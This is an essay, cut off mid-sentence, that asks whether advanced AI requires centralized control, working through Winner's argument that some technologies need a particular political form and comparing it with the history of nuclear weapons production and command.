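# Does advanced AI require centralized control, as nuclear weapons are said to?

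## The argument that some technologies require a political form

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a technology that only a strict central authority can manage. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) used them to argue that some technologies require a particular political form. He called the atom bomb "an inherently political artifact" and wrote that a weapon so lethal must be controlled by "a centralized, rigidly hierarchical chain of command" closed to any influence that might make it unpredictable. In his view, this need comes from the weapon, so it is the same in a democracy as in a dictatorship. Winner thought the reasons would be clear to anyone and did not defend them. He also did not examine how states have commanded their weapons in practice.

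The argument is easy to apply to artificial intelligence (AI). People who compare frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, with nuclear weapons can point to what the models cost, the harm a user could do with one, the ease of copying them, and the rivalry between the states that want them. If any of these makes central control necessary, a society that wants the technology will have to accept that control, and much of the debate over whether AI should be open or closed, private or public, is beside the point. Otherwise, central control is one policy among others, and its supporters have to argue for it on its merits. Much therefore depends on what "require" means, and Winner was more careful about this than his sentence about the bomb suggests.

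### Two ways of being political

Winner defined politics as arrangements of power and authority in human associations, and what people do within those arrangements. He argued against a maxim common among social scientists, that what matters is the social and economic system around a technology, not the hardware. He granted that the maxim corrects technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and then molds society to fit. But taken literally, the maxim implies that hardware makes no difference, and Winner saw two ways in which it does.

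In the first, the design or arrangement of a device settles a dispute in a community, although another design would have settled it differently. Winner's best-known example is the roughly two hundred low overpasses on Long Island's parkways, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. On Winner's account, Robert Moses, who directed New York's public works from the 1920s to the 1970s, had them built low to keep out twelve-foot buses, and so to keep the poor and black New Yorkers who would have ridden the buses away from the public park at Jones Beach. Another example is a Chicago reaper factory in the 1880s. Its owner, Cyrus McCormick II, spent an estimated $500,000 on molding machines that unskilled men could run. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, but by then he had used them to break the skilled molders' union.

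A technology can have such an effect without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cost more than $50,000, so only large growers could afford it. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the harvest grew, and the industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. Winner knew of no one who had claimed that this was a plot.

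All these technologies are flexible, since a bridge could be built higher or a harvester smaller. The second way a technology can be political is the one that concerns the bomb. Proponents of this argument hold that some technologies are not flexible in this way, so a society that chooses one of them also chooses a certain kind of political order. When Winner printed a version of his essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* in his book *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), he added a word to his statement of this view to make the choice unalterable. The idea predates Winner's essay. In the 1960s Lewis Mumford, a historian of cities and technology, held that authoritarian and democratic kinds of technology have existed side by side since the late neolithic. In the 1970s the environmentalist Denis Hayes warned that a society might be able to rely safely on nuclear power only if it became totalitarian.

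The important choices about a flexible technology concern its features, such as the route of a power line or who may log in to a computer system. When a technology is inherently political, the important choice is whether to have it at all, because neither a later redesign nor a change from capitalism to socialism would alter its effects much. Winner added that one large system can contain both flexible and intractable components. People can easily overlook this when they ask about "AI" as if it were a single thing.

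### Requirement and compatibility, inside and outside

The argument that a technology is inherently political has two versions. In the stronger version, the requirement claim, the technology cannot work unless people create and maintain certain social conditions. Winner compared this to a car's need for wheels. The need is practical rather than logical, since a car without wheels is conceivable but cannot be driven. In the weaker version, the compatibility claim, the technology fits some social conditions much better than others but does not strictly require them.

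A second distinction is between internal conditions, which concern the social order inside the organization that runs the technology, and external conditions, which concern the order of the society around it. For example, a factory may need discipline on the shop floor while the town outside governs itself as it likes.

Winner's main example of an internal requirement comes from Friedrich Engels's *On Authority*, an 1872 essay against the anarchists. Engels asked readers to suppose that the revolution had already happened and the workers owned the mills. Cotton would still pass through at least six successive operations, mostly in different rooms, and all would depend on one steam engine. Everyone would therefore have to keep the same hours, and someone would have to settle questions that came up in each room about materials and methods. Engels concluded that authority, which he defined as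 "the imposition of the will of another upon ours", would survive the change of owners.

Winner writes that the workers must submit to "the persons in charge of factory operations", but he leaves out that Engels would let either a delegate at the head of each branch of labor decide or, if possible, the workers by majority vote. For railways too, Engels allowed either a single delegate or a committee that carries out what the majority has resolved. He thought it unavoidable that individuals obey a common decision, which is a much weaker requirement than that one person, or a few, make it. He demanded obedience to the will of one person only for a ship on the high seas, and there he had moments of danger in mind.

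The table sorts Winner's examples by both distinctions.

| | Internal conditions | External conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement claim | The cotton mill of Engels, where everyone has to obey common decisions; the atom bomb and its chain of command | Nuclear power plants, if Hayes was right that relying on them safely may take a totalitarian state |
| Compatibility claim | Large industrial systems, which work well under central management and may or may not need it | Solar power, which its advocates think suits a democratic and egalitarian society |

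Some examples are hard to classify. Winner quoted a writer who held that whoever accepts nuclear plants also accepts a "techno-scientific-industrial-military elite" to run them. This condition is internal if the elite only runs the plants, but becomes external if the elite comes to run the country. Winner also had doubts about the solar advocates, because he expected the effects of renewable energy to depend on the hardware and institutions that people built around it.

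Winner argued that the bomb requires authoritarian control within the organization that manages it, and that democracies must try to keep the accompanying habits of mind from spreading to the rest of political life. He feared they would spread anyway. As evidence he cited a study of American executives who wondered how one man, one vote could suit a government if it did not suit a firm, though he called such findings "far from conclusive". So even if the bomb needs a rigid chain of command, it does not follow that a country with bombs needs a rigid government. Likewise, the danger of an AI model does not by itself show that society must be centralized.

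### The requirement claim as an argument

Winner did not lay out the requirement claim step by step, but his examples share a structure, and it has four premises.

1. The technology has a fixed property, one that nobody can remove without giving up the technology.
2. Without a certain form of authority, that property causes a failure that people cannot tolerate.
3. No other design and no other institution prevents the failure.
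4. Society keeps the technology.

If all four premises are true, society has to create and maintain that form of authority. For the bomb, the fixed property is its destructive power, without which it would be useless, and the intolerable failure is an unauthorized explosion. The third premise comes from Winner's remark that "there is no other way", and the fourth from his qualification that all this holds as long as the bomb "exists at all".

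The third premise is the hardest to establish because it is a claim about every alternative, including those nobody has tried. A long record of central control does not prove it, since states might have controlled a weapon centrally because they preferred to, not because they had to. Winner himself asked whether the pattern comes from intractable properties of the technology or whether a governing body or ruling class imposed it for its own purposes.

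The ship at sea is the oldest test case. Plato, as Winner recounts, used it to argue that states need firm rule just as ships do, and Engels used it to argue about technology directly. The premises look strong. Everyone is on the same ship, which can hold only one course at a time, and in a storm there is no time to vote. But these premises support only the narrow conclusion that one person must be able to give orders in an emergency. They don't establish who should appoint the captain, whether the crew can dismiss him in port, or who should choose the destination. Winner mentioned the idea that sailors ought to share in the command, as a moral claim to weigh against the practical one.

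The essay ends by returning to the ship, now out of service and tied up at the dock, where it "needs only a caretaker". The hull and rigging have not changed, so the property in the first premise must belong to the ship under sail, in dangerous water, with people aboard, and not to the ship alone. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each phase in a technology's life. An AI model also has phases, since its developers build it, then store it, then put it to work, and a form of authority that is necessary in one phase may be pointless in another.

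Railways are a harder case, and probably a more typical one. In *The Visible Hand* (1977), the business historian Alfred Chandler argued that railway technology required the first administrative hierarchies in American business. On Winner's account of the book, moving goods and passengers safely and regularly over a wide area, and maintaining the locomotives, track and stations, required managers in many places, with middle and top executives to monitor and coordinate them. The small family firm, until then the normal form of business, could not do the job in most cases, in this account.

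The first premise holds well enough, since a railway spreads over a region and its trains have to share the track. The second holds only in part. A collision is an intolerable failure, but a slower or more expensive service is only a loss, and part of the case for central management of refineries, pipelines and similar systems rests on economies of scale and speed. On the third premise, Chandler's evidence rules out only one rival form of organization, the family firm. Winner mentioned two often-cited alternatives, assembly teams in Swedish car plants and worker-managed factories in Yugoslavia, but declined to settle the matter. Chandler acknowledged that culture, ideology and political systems affect how different nations meet the same technical demands, although he seems to have thought there was little room for variation.

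The railways therefore support a compatibility claim. Central management suits them and is usual, but nobody has shown that they would stop running without it. Winner came close to this conclusion himself. He added that evidence alone could not decide whether such systems require hierarchy, because what counts as practically necessary depends on how much speed, money or safety people would give up for something else, such as a say in their own work. In his experience, people who wanted to make such trades tended to lose the argument when others replied that this was "no way to run a railroad".

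Winner observed that people have the most choice over a flexible technology when they first introduce it. Equipment, investment and habit then fix the early decisions in place, until the original flexibility is gone for all practical purposes. By then, the technology can look as if its nature required the arrangement it happens to have. Finding that AI is centralized now, and would be expensive to decentralize, therefore doesn't establish the first premise, because the cause could be either the technology or the decisions of the companies that got there first.

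### What the critics leave standing

The best-known attack on Winner's essay concerns the bridges. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to Robert Caro's biography of Moses and found that it rested there on two conversations. An engineer who had worked for Moses told Caro that Moses had instructed him to build low. A regional planner had measured the overpasses with a yardstick and drawn his own conclusion, which he described to Caro almost half a century later. Other facts weaken the story. Parkways throughout the United States barred buses and other commercial vehicles, with one apparent exception near Washington, so Moses could hardly have let buses onto his. People could also reach the Long Island beaches by rail and by a dense network of ordinary roads. Moses did veto a rail branch to Jones Beach, but in 1951 he also complained that an 80-cent fare kept poorer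 families away from the beaches.

If Joerges is right, Winner loses the bridges, his most famous example of the flexible kind of technology, but his argument about the bomb does not depend on them. James (2015), a contributor to a historians' mailing list, pointed out that the bridges take up only three paragraphs of Winner's essay, and said he had always thought the argument about nuclear power was stronger.

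However, Joerges (1999) went further in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, a reply to his critics. He said that his version of the Moses story could also be told differently, that he had picked revisionist sources with care, and that his real objection applied to "any technical artefact", not only bridges. He proposed looking for the power of things in the words of the people who speak for them. Applied to the bomb, this means examining the officers, scientists and officials who declare a form of control necessary, and what they gain when others believe them. Their interest is a good reason to check their claims, but people can benefit from claims that are true, and a bomb's destructive power does not depend on who speaks for it.

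Woolgar and Cooper (1999), the critics he was replying to, had taken a more radical position. In *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, they treated the bridge story as an urban legend that would survive any debunking. Joerges quotes them as saying that technology "does and does not have politics". They thought that artifacts were essentially ambivalent, and that it was therefore a mistake to declare one effect of a device definitive, whether as Winner did or as a debunker would. James reports that some readers saw them as relativists avoiding the question, while others saw a fair reminder that historians seldom find conclusive evidence.

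This dispute has its background in a school of research called the social construction of technology. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) founded the school with the thesis that technical artifacts, like scientific facts, are social constructs. On that view, a supposedly fixed property always has a history in which people came to agree on what the thing was and what counted as its working. The sociologist Bruno Latour, as Joerges presents him, held a related but more material view, that a thing's power lies in its connections with other things. Joerges gives the example of a wall, which stops a man who runs at it with his head but not a man in a tank.

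The wall is the most useful part of this literature for assessing the four premises. Whether a property of a technology causes a failure depends on the technology's surroundings, which people can change. A lock, an inspector or a rival organization may do the job assigned to a central commander. Constructivists thus give a reason to be slow to grant the third premise, but not to think it always false, since in some cases people may find no substitute. According to Joerges, Winner replied to the constructivists in 1993 that their semantic games were frivolous at a time when technological systems were becoming more precarious and more dangerous to life.

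Winner himself limited the requirement claim more than any of his critics did. He conceded that, because human beings make and maintain these systems, nothing is "required" in "an absolute sense". People could scrap the bomb or accept the failure. The requirement holds only if they do neither, which is why the argument needs the fourth premise. Premises two and four both involve a choice, however obvious it may seem to the people making it.

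Winner also argued that once people have built a technology and rely on it, arguments from necessity displace other kinds of moral and political reasoning, and those who resist come to look like dreamers. He drew on the legal scholar Russell Ayres, who had made a similar forecast about the policing of plutonium. This claim is about what persuades people, so it does not depend on the premises being true. A society could centralize control over AI because its leaders mistakenly believed they had no alternative.

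### Tanks and muskets

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, an article published in October 1945, ten weeks after Hiroshima, George Orwell wrote that the most urgent question about the bomb was how difficult it was to make. He proposed a historical rule that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes "inherently tyrannical", and muskets, rifles and hand grenades "inherently democratic".

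Orwell's best example was the musket, which worked fairly well and could be made almost anywhere. He thought this made the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could still make it and smugglers could move it, so Boers, Bulgars and Moroccans could fight for their independence, sometimes with success. After that, he argued, every advance favored the state over the individual. By his count, five states could wage large-scale war in 1939, and three in 1945. He thought the bomb, which perhaps three or four countries had the industry to make, would continue the trend and leave a few unconquerable super-states in a permanent "cold war".

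Orwell's rule is a compatibility claim about external conditions, since he said it was generally true but no doubt had exceptions. Winner argues that the bomb centralizes authority because it is so dangerous, whereas Orwell argues that it does so because it is so expensive. The bomb of 1945 was both, so it was easy to overlook that danger and expense are separate reasons for centralization.

Winner's and Orwell's arguments diverge in a case Orwell himself imagined, in which the bomb was as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock. He wrote that such a bomb might have plunged the world into barbarism, or might have meant the end of national sovereignty and of the centralized police state. Winner's reasoning implies that it would need strict control even more, because so many people could set one off, while Orwell's implies that no authority could keep control of it. Central control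 of a cheap, dangerous technology could therefore be necessary but impossible. Cost is also hard to treat as a fixed property of a technology, because prices fall as manufacturers learn. A weapon that only three states can afford in one decade may be affordable for thirty in another.

### Language models, and four kinds of central control

Applying this argument to AI requires a few technical terms. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer works through an enormous amount of text and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. Further rounds of adjustment shape how it answers. Running the model means using the finished weights to calculate a reply to a request. Both training and running a model take computing power, or compute, which developers measure in arithmetic operations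 (FLOP) or in the number of chips. Training a frontier model takes a vast amount of compute in one long effort, while a single reply takes little.

A model's weights are a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without the help or permission of the company that trained it. Most people never see the file, because they send their requests to a company's servers and get back only the replies. Some developers publish the weights of their models, called open-weight models, for anyone to download. Published weights are very hard to take back, because the developer can't erase the copies on other people's machines.

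Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, has applied Orwell's question to language models. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Stanley (2025) wrote that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, language models looked to him like a tank, because only a few giant companies had the expertise, data and money to make one. By August 2025 he found the picture much less clear and saw reason to hope for something more like a musket. More organizations could build models, openly available models could plausibly reach the top tier, and developers had compressed models so far that people could do useful work on their own machines.

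He named three things to watch:

- whether training and running a model turns out to be big science, on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a particle collider, or something that many groups can afford;
- whether people can run the models they want on their own hardware, out of reach of a company that might censor them or read their queries;
- whether open-source models and research stay healthy enough that no company gains a monopoly on the models people want.

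Like Orwell, Stanley made a compatibility claim, and he said explicitly that design and law can work against a technology's tendencies. Broadcast television lends itself to despotic government, but independent control and competition rules can guard against this. The photocopier helped Soviet dissidents, but a manufacturer can build in a hidden mark that links each page to one machine. In his worst case, a handful of companies control the models everybody uses and could filter what people learn, watch what they ask and shut out customers they dislike.

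All three of Stanley's tests concern who can build and run a model, not what happens when somebody uses one to do harm, which is the problem Winner's passage on the bomb raises. If all three came out as Stanley hopes, they would show that central control of AI is avoidable, but not whether people could live without it. The comparison with a musket is reassuring on that second question because one musket cannot destroy a city.

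"Centralized control" is itself too loose a phrase for the argument, because with AI it can mean at least four things:

- concentrated ownership, in which a few organizations own the models and the machines that train and run them;
- secure custody, in which whoever holds the weights guards the file against theft and copying;
- restricted access, in which somebody decides who may use a model and for what;
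- state authority over use, in which a government has the last word on what people do with the model.

A state with nuclear weapons owns them, guards them, limits who may touch them and decides whether to use them. Because the four occur together, Winner did not need to say which of them the chain of command was for. With AI they separate easily. A company that sells its model's replies to anyone online owns and guards the model but hardly restricts access. If ten rival firms each guarded their weights closely, there would be custody without much concentration of ownership. A developer that publishes its weights gives up custody and most of its power over access, though the chips used for training may belong to as few owners as before. Governments already have authority over the use of things that millions of people own, such as cars.

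Central control of AI can mean concentrated ownership, custody of model weights, restricted access, or state authority, and each argument for central control supports only some of these. If advanced AI remains expensive to develop, that favors concentrated ownership. The danger of misuse is a reason for custody and restricted access, though custody is difficult because files are easy to copy. Rivalry between states bears on state authority, as does the question of whether a government would leave such a powerful technology in private hands. Even if developers must guard their weights, that would not settle how many developers there should be, or whether any of them should take orders from a ministry of defense.

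## Whether nuclear weapons require centralized control

Winner wrote of a single chain of command over the bomb, but a state with nuclear weapons has three separate tasks: making them, guarding them against theft and misuse, and deciding whether to fire them. It can centralize control of one task and divide control of another. Nine states now have nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea), and their arrangements differ enough to test Winner's claim that there is "no other way".

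### Making the explosive

An atomic bomb works by fission. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Very few materials can sustain this reaction fast enough to explode. Bomb makers have relied on two of these fissile materials, uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and both are hard to get.

Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by mass, which differs by only about one percent. In gaseous diffusion, the method used at the largest wartime plant, pumps force a uranium gas through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules get through slightly more often. One pass multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.0043 at best. Weapon designers usually want uranium that is about 90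 percent uranium-235, which means multiplying the natural ratio by about 1,240. That would take more than 1,600 passes, even in an ideal plant.

Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium by ordinary means because the two are different elements. But plutonium hardly exists in nature, so it has to be made from uranium-238 in a reactor. Workers then have to dissolve the spent fuel, which is so radioactive that they handle it by remote control behind thick walls.

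These plants account for the size of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program, more than the Los Alamos laboratory where physicists designed the weapon. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein put the project's cost to the end of 1945 at about $1.9 billion in the dollars of the time. About 80 percent went to plants for fissile material and only 4 percent to Los Alamos. In his view, the bomb was more a feat of industrial production than of science, and Germany never came close to one because it never reached the industrial stage. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives an average of $5 billion in 1996 prices for each of the first four devices. The next bomb cost far less because most of the money had paid for plants that went on producing.

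The Manhattan Project had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Many workers left and had to be replaced, so Wellerstein estimated that about half a million people worked on it in total during the war. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, a fifth of the construction workers left in an average month, and three resigned for every one who was fired. He also cited estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb.

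Orwell was therefore right that only a rich state could make the bomb in 1945. But the government did not have to run all the work it paid for. DuPont built and operated Hanford, and Union Carbide ran the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Private firms also built and managed the towns where the workers lived, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*.

The cost of building nuclear weapons has also fallen. Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it, use a small fraction of the electricity that gaseous diffusion needs and fit into buildings that are easier to hide. Pakistan built its enrichment program on centrifuge designs that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. South Africa made six bombs using a different enrichment method. Determined middle-income and even poor states could thus afford to build a bomb. No private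 group is known to have made enough fissile material for one.

### What a small team can do without secrets

If fissile material is the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon, designing one should be comparatively easy. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, one of the two American centers for weapon design, began testing this with the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to get the bomb. The laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a "credible" weapon from public sources alone. A third joined in 1965, and one of the first two left in 1966. They could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that the supervisors' reactions wouldn't give them clues. They chose the harder of the two wartime designs, a bomb in which explosives compress plutonium from all sides, partly because it was the more interesting problem. By the end of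 1966, after about three man-years of work, they had a final design. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that gets government documents declassified, has published the surviving records.

The experiment's reputation overstates how certain it is that the bomb would have worked. James Frank, the senior Livermore designer who edited the report, told the two remaining physicists that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. However, Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, pointed out that this is a recollection from decades later, and that censors have removed the report's technical verdict. In the remaining text, two Livermore reviewers wrote that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with some of the team's numbers and that confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted.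 Wellerstein suspected that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most. The physicists were also not typical, since Frank placed them in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates.

Even with a perfect design, the three physicists could not have afforded to build a bomb. The report's costing assumed a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants to produce 50 kilograms of plutonium, at a typical estimate of $60 million, with several hundred staff and running costs of about $10 million a year. A small state could pay that, so the experiment is evidence about how far secrecy can slow the spread of the bomb to other governments. It is weak evidence about whether private groups could build one.

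In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that designing nuclear weapons is harder than it looks on paper, because it depends partly on tacit knowledge. This is skill that people have not put into words, and perhaps cannot, and that they learn mostly by practice and from one another. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. In a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), they also compared what physicists knew in 1943 with what Los Alamos then had to do. The physicist Eugene Wigner had told a colleague that putting a bomb together would be easy once the plutonium was available. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff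 of about 3,000. The worst surprise came in 1944, when the laboratory found that plutonium from reactors emitted so many stray neutrons that the planned gun-type plutonium bomb would probably have fizzled, and had to abandon that design.

The two sociologists argued that even the Soviet and British programs had to reinvent the bomb more than copy it, though both started from an American design and the Soviets had a spy's description of it. If designers stopped work for two generations, their skills might die out, and in that sense humanity could "uninvent" the bomb. But the sociologists acknowledged that later builders would know the task can be done, that they could acquire some of the skill in civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons work, and that there may be simpler routes to a crude bomb.

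Tacit knowledge favors a large, lasting organization in which experienced people review the work of newcomers. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in a CIA journal, Dennis likewise wrote that to build a bomb a country needs, among other things, institutions able to manage a large construction project. But neither point implies that the world can have only one such organization, or that its staff must obey a single commander in the way Winner had in mind. His argument for that kind of command has to rest on what happens once the weapons exist.

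### Always and never

The central problem of nuclear command is usually called the always/never dilemma, a term from the political scientist Peter Feaver. The weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and must never go off by accident or without authorization. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) describes the dilemma's consequences.

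The risk of theft, accident or mutiny is a reason to centralize control of nuclear weapons, but the risk of a strike that kills the leadership is a reason to spread control out. A coded lock, for example, keeps a thief or a rogue officer from arming a weapon. But if the only people with the code die in the first minutes of a war, the country can't use its weapons. Giving the code to commanders in the field prevents this, but it also raises the risk of unauthorized use, since more people can then start a war.

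Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons more tightly than other weapons of any kind. This demand complicates matters further because the people best placed to act after an attack on the capital are mostly military officers. If the president dies, the legal line of succession runs through congressional leaders and cabinet members, few of whom would be ready to manage a nuclear war. If command passed instead to the highest-ranking surviving officer, broken communications could leave several people each believing they were in charge.

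Scholars call a system assertive if the center keeps the ability to use the weapons and delegative if lower commanders have it. War on the Rocks notes that each nuclear state has balanced the two slightly differently at different times, and that states have moved back and forth between them. Winner considers only the requirement that weapons never be used without authorization. If that were the only requirement, a weapon that nobody could fire would meet it best.

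### How the United States commanded its weapons

The only two nuclear attacks in history took place under a loose form of delegation. Under an order of July 25, 1945, the air force was to drop the first bomb as soon as the weather allowed after about August 3, and further bombs as they became ready, so the Nagasaki attack needed no new decision from President Truman. On August 10 he told the military to drop no more without his express authority. A 1948 policy paper confirmed that the decision to use atomic weapons belonged to the president.

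At first civilians also had physical custody of the bombs, through the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1948 Truman refused to give the bombs to the armed forces, but from 1951 on he and Eisenhower gradually transferred them, because bombs in a civilian depot would have been of little use in a sudden war.

Eisenhower then delegated part of the authority to use nuclear weapons. In 1956 the National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy* let the president decide on "such authorization as may be given in advance", and in May 1957 Eisenhower approved guidelines for it. The instructions that followed, which Burr (2001) published in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, let top commanders use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president in time. They covered both a nuclear attack on the United States and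 a major assault on large American forces abroad. Burr reads them as allowing the commander in Europe to answer a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons even if the invaders had used none.

Eisenhower worried about the risk and had the drafts tightened so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He said that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had not shown them to anyone. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor.

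Up to seven commanders had advance authority to use nuclear weapons between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, by Feaver and Geers's count. A plan under President Johnson called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked, if the president had died or could not be found. In 1968 his advisers recommended that commanders be able to limit the response to one country. In 1976 the government reportedly planned to withdraw at least some of the advance authority. Whether any remains is secret, but the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, a report on documents released in 1998, cited unnamed sources who said that some elements remained.

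While these instructions were in force, the US chain of command could start at several points, so it was not the single, rigid chain that Winner thought the bomb required. Winner could not have known this in 1980, because the instructions first came to light a few years later.

The technical means of central control also arrived late. Coded locks, which the military calls permissive action links, did not exist for the first decade and a half of the nuclear age. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe, where the worry was as much about allies as about rogue officers. Archive documents on OpEdNews record that members of Congress asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of bombs that hung under other NATO countries' fighter-bombers. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on coded locks for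 Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. The missiles later got them, but Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command set every code to eight zeros so that nothing could delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Missile submarines went without coded locks for decades and relied on procedures that required several crew members to act together.

Feaver and Geers explain why giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons conflicts with locking the weapons. A commander who has to act after losing all contact with the president must already hold everything needed to issue a valid order. That commander can therefore also make an unauthorized order look valid to everyone further down the chain of command, and the only remaining safeguard is the commander's integrity.

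### Other states, other arrangements

Other nuclear states have found different answers to the same dilemma.

| State | Who can order use | Main safeguard against unauthorized use | If the leadership is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president | Coded locks; at least two people for every critical step | Legal successors; any advance authority is secret |
| Britain | The prime minister or a chosen deputy | Naval discipline and joint action by the crew | A sealed letter aboard each submarine |
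| Soviet Union, later Russia | The top political and military leaders | Codes and central transmission of orders | The Perimeter system |
| China | The Communist Party's top military body | Long-standing storage of most warheads away from missiles | Not public |
| India | A political council under the prime minister | Long-standing division of weapons among agencies | Alternate chains of command, details secret |
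| Pakistan | A council of ministers and service chiefs | Codes and separate storage, by official accounts | Not public |

Britain has gone furthest in trusting the crews who would launch its nuclear weapons. It keeps the weapons on four submarines, at least one of which is always at sea, and has never fitted their missiles with a lock that needs a code from shore. Each new prime minister writes a letter by hand to each submarine's commander, who may open it only if an attack has destroyed the government. The choices reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, putting the submarine under an ally's command, and leaving the decision to the commander. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread. These letters of last resort are an unusual form of central control, because they give a prime minister's wishes force after the prime minister's death but depend on a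 few officers to carry them out.

The Soviet Union, which distrusted its officers more, relied on machinery. Perimeter, which went into service in 1985, was designed to allow retaliation if a strike killed the leaders in Moscow. By the accounts of people who worked on it, the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. The system then checked whether sensors registered nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and whether the links to the General Staff had failed. If both were true, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch command rockets that would fly over the country and radio firing orders to the surviving missiles. The designers considered a version without a crew, but the leadership reportedly rejected it. So even the most centralized nuclear state left the final launch decision to a few duty officers whom no living superior could overrule.

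India and China long protected their nuclear weapons by storing the parts separately. In India, civilian scientists held the nuclear cores while the armed forces held the missiles, so neither could use the weapons without the other. China kept most of its warheads in central storage, away from the missiles. Weapons stored this way are slow to fire, which suits both countries' policy of never using nuclear weapons first. The separation is now weakening because submarine missiles, and newer land-based missiles kept ready in sealed canisters or silos, need their warheads already installed.

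Pakistan faces a stronger neighbor, India, and does not rule out striking first. Its command authority is a committee under the prime minister that includes the military chiefs. The committee is usually described as deciding by consensus, with the chairman casting the final vote, but in practice the army has the most influence. Pakistan's short-range missiles, built to stop an Indian invasion, would be of little use if officers near the front had to wait too long for permission to fire. The political scientist Vipin Narang (2020) observed that some states need their force to work in the worst case and may change their command arrangements as a crisis unfolds, so a state can be assertive in peacetime and delegative in a war.

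In several of these arrangements, states protect their weapons by dividing control. Two American officers have to turn their keys together. Indian agencies held different parts of one weapon, and under NATO's sharing arrangements Americans guard bombs that allied pilots would drop. Requiring several people to agree makes an unauthorized launch harder without putting anyone in sole command. If the only aim were to prevent such a launch, it would make sense to give many people a veto. Giving one person sole authority to fire therefore needs another justification, usually the need for speed or the need to keep the decision away from the generals.

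### State monopoly and the failure of international ownership

US nuclear law began with an almost complete state monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, passed a year after Hiroshima, made the new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissile material in the country and, apart from small research installations, of every plant that could make it. The act also barred patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making fissile material. It created a category of secret information, called restricted data, that includes information about weapons from the moment anyone thinks of it, so such information is "born classified". Twenty years later, this rule applied to the Livermore physicists' design even though they had worked only from public sources, and they needed security clearances to read what they had written.

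Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954 to build a civilian nuclear industry. Private companies could now own and run reactors if the commission licensed them, but the government owned the fissile material in their fuel until a 1964 law allowed private ownership. Weapons remained a state monopoly throughout. Today Urenco, a company owned by the British and Dutch states and two German utilities, enriches uranium in New Mexico under a federal license. The machines that make reactor fuel could make bomb material if their operators ran them differently, yet the United States relies on licenses, guards and inspections. Congress thus decided that regulated private ownership could secure the material without the monopoly of 1946.

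That same year, some Americans concluded that even a national monopoly was dangerous, because several countries would soon each have one. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a board of consultants for a plan to control atomic energy worldwide. David Lilienthal chaired the board, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its leading thinker. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 argued that inspection alone would fail. If each nation ran its own enrichment plants and reactors, inspectors would have to catch governments with strong reasons to cheat, in plants that were only a step away from making explosives. The report proposed instead that an international authority own the uranium and run all the dangerous plants, leaving nations only the safe work. The plants would be spread across many countries, so if a government seized those on its own soil, the others would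 know at once and would have time to respond and plants of their own.

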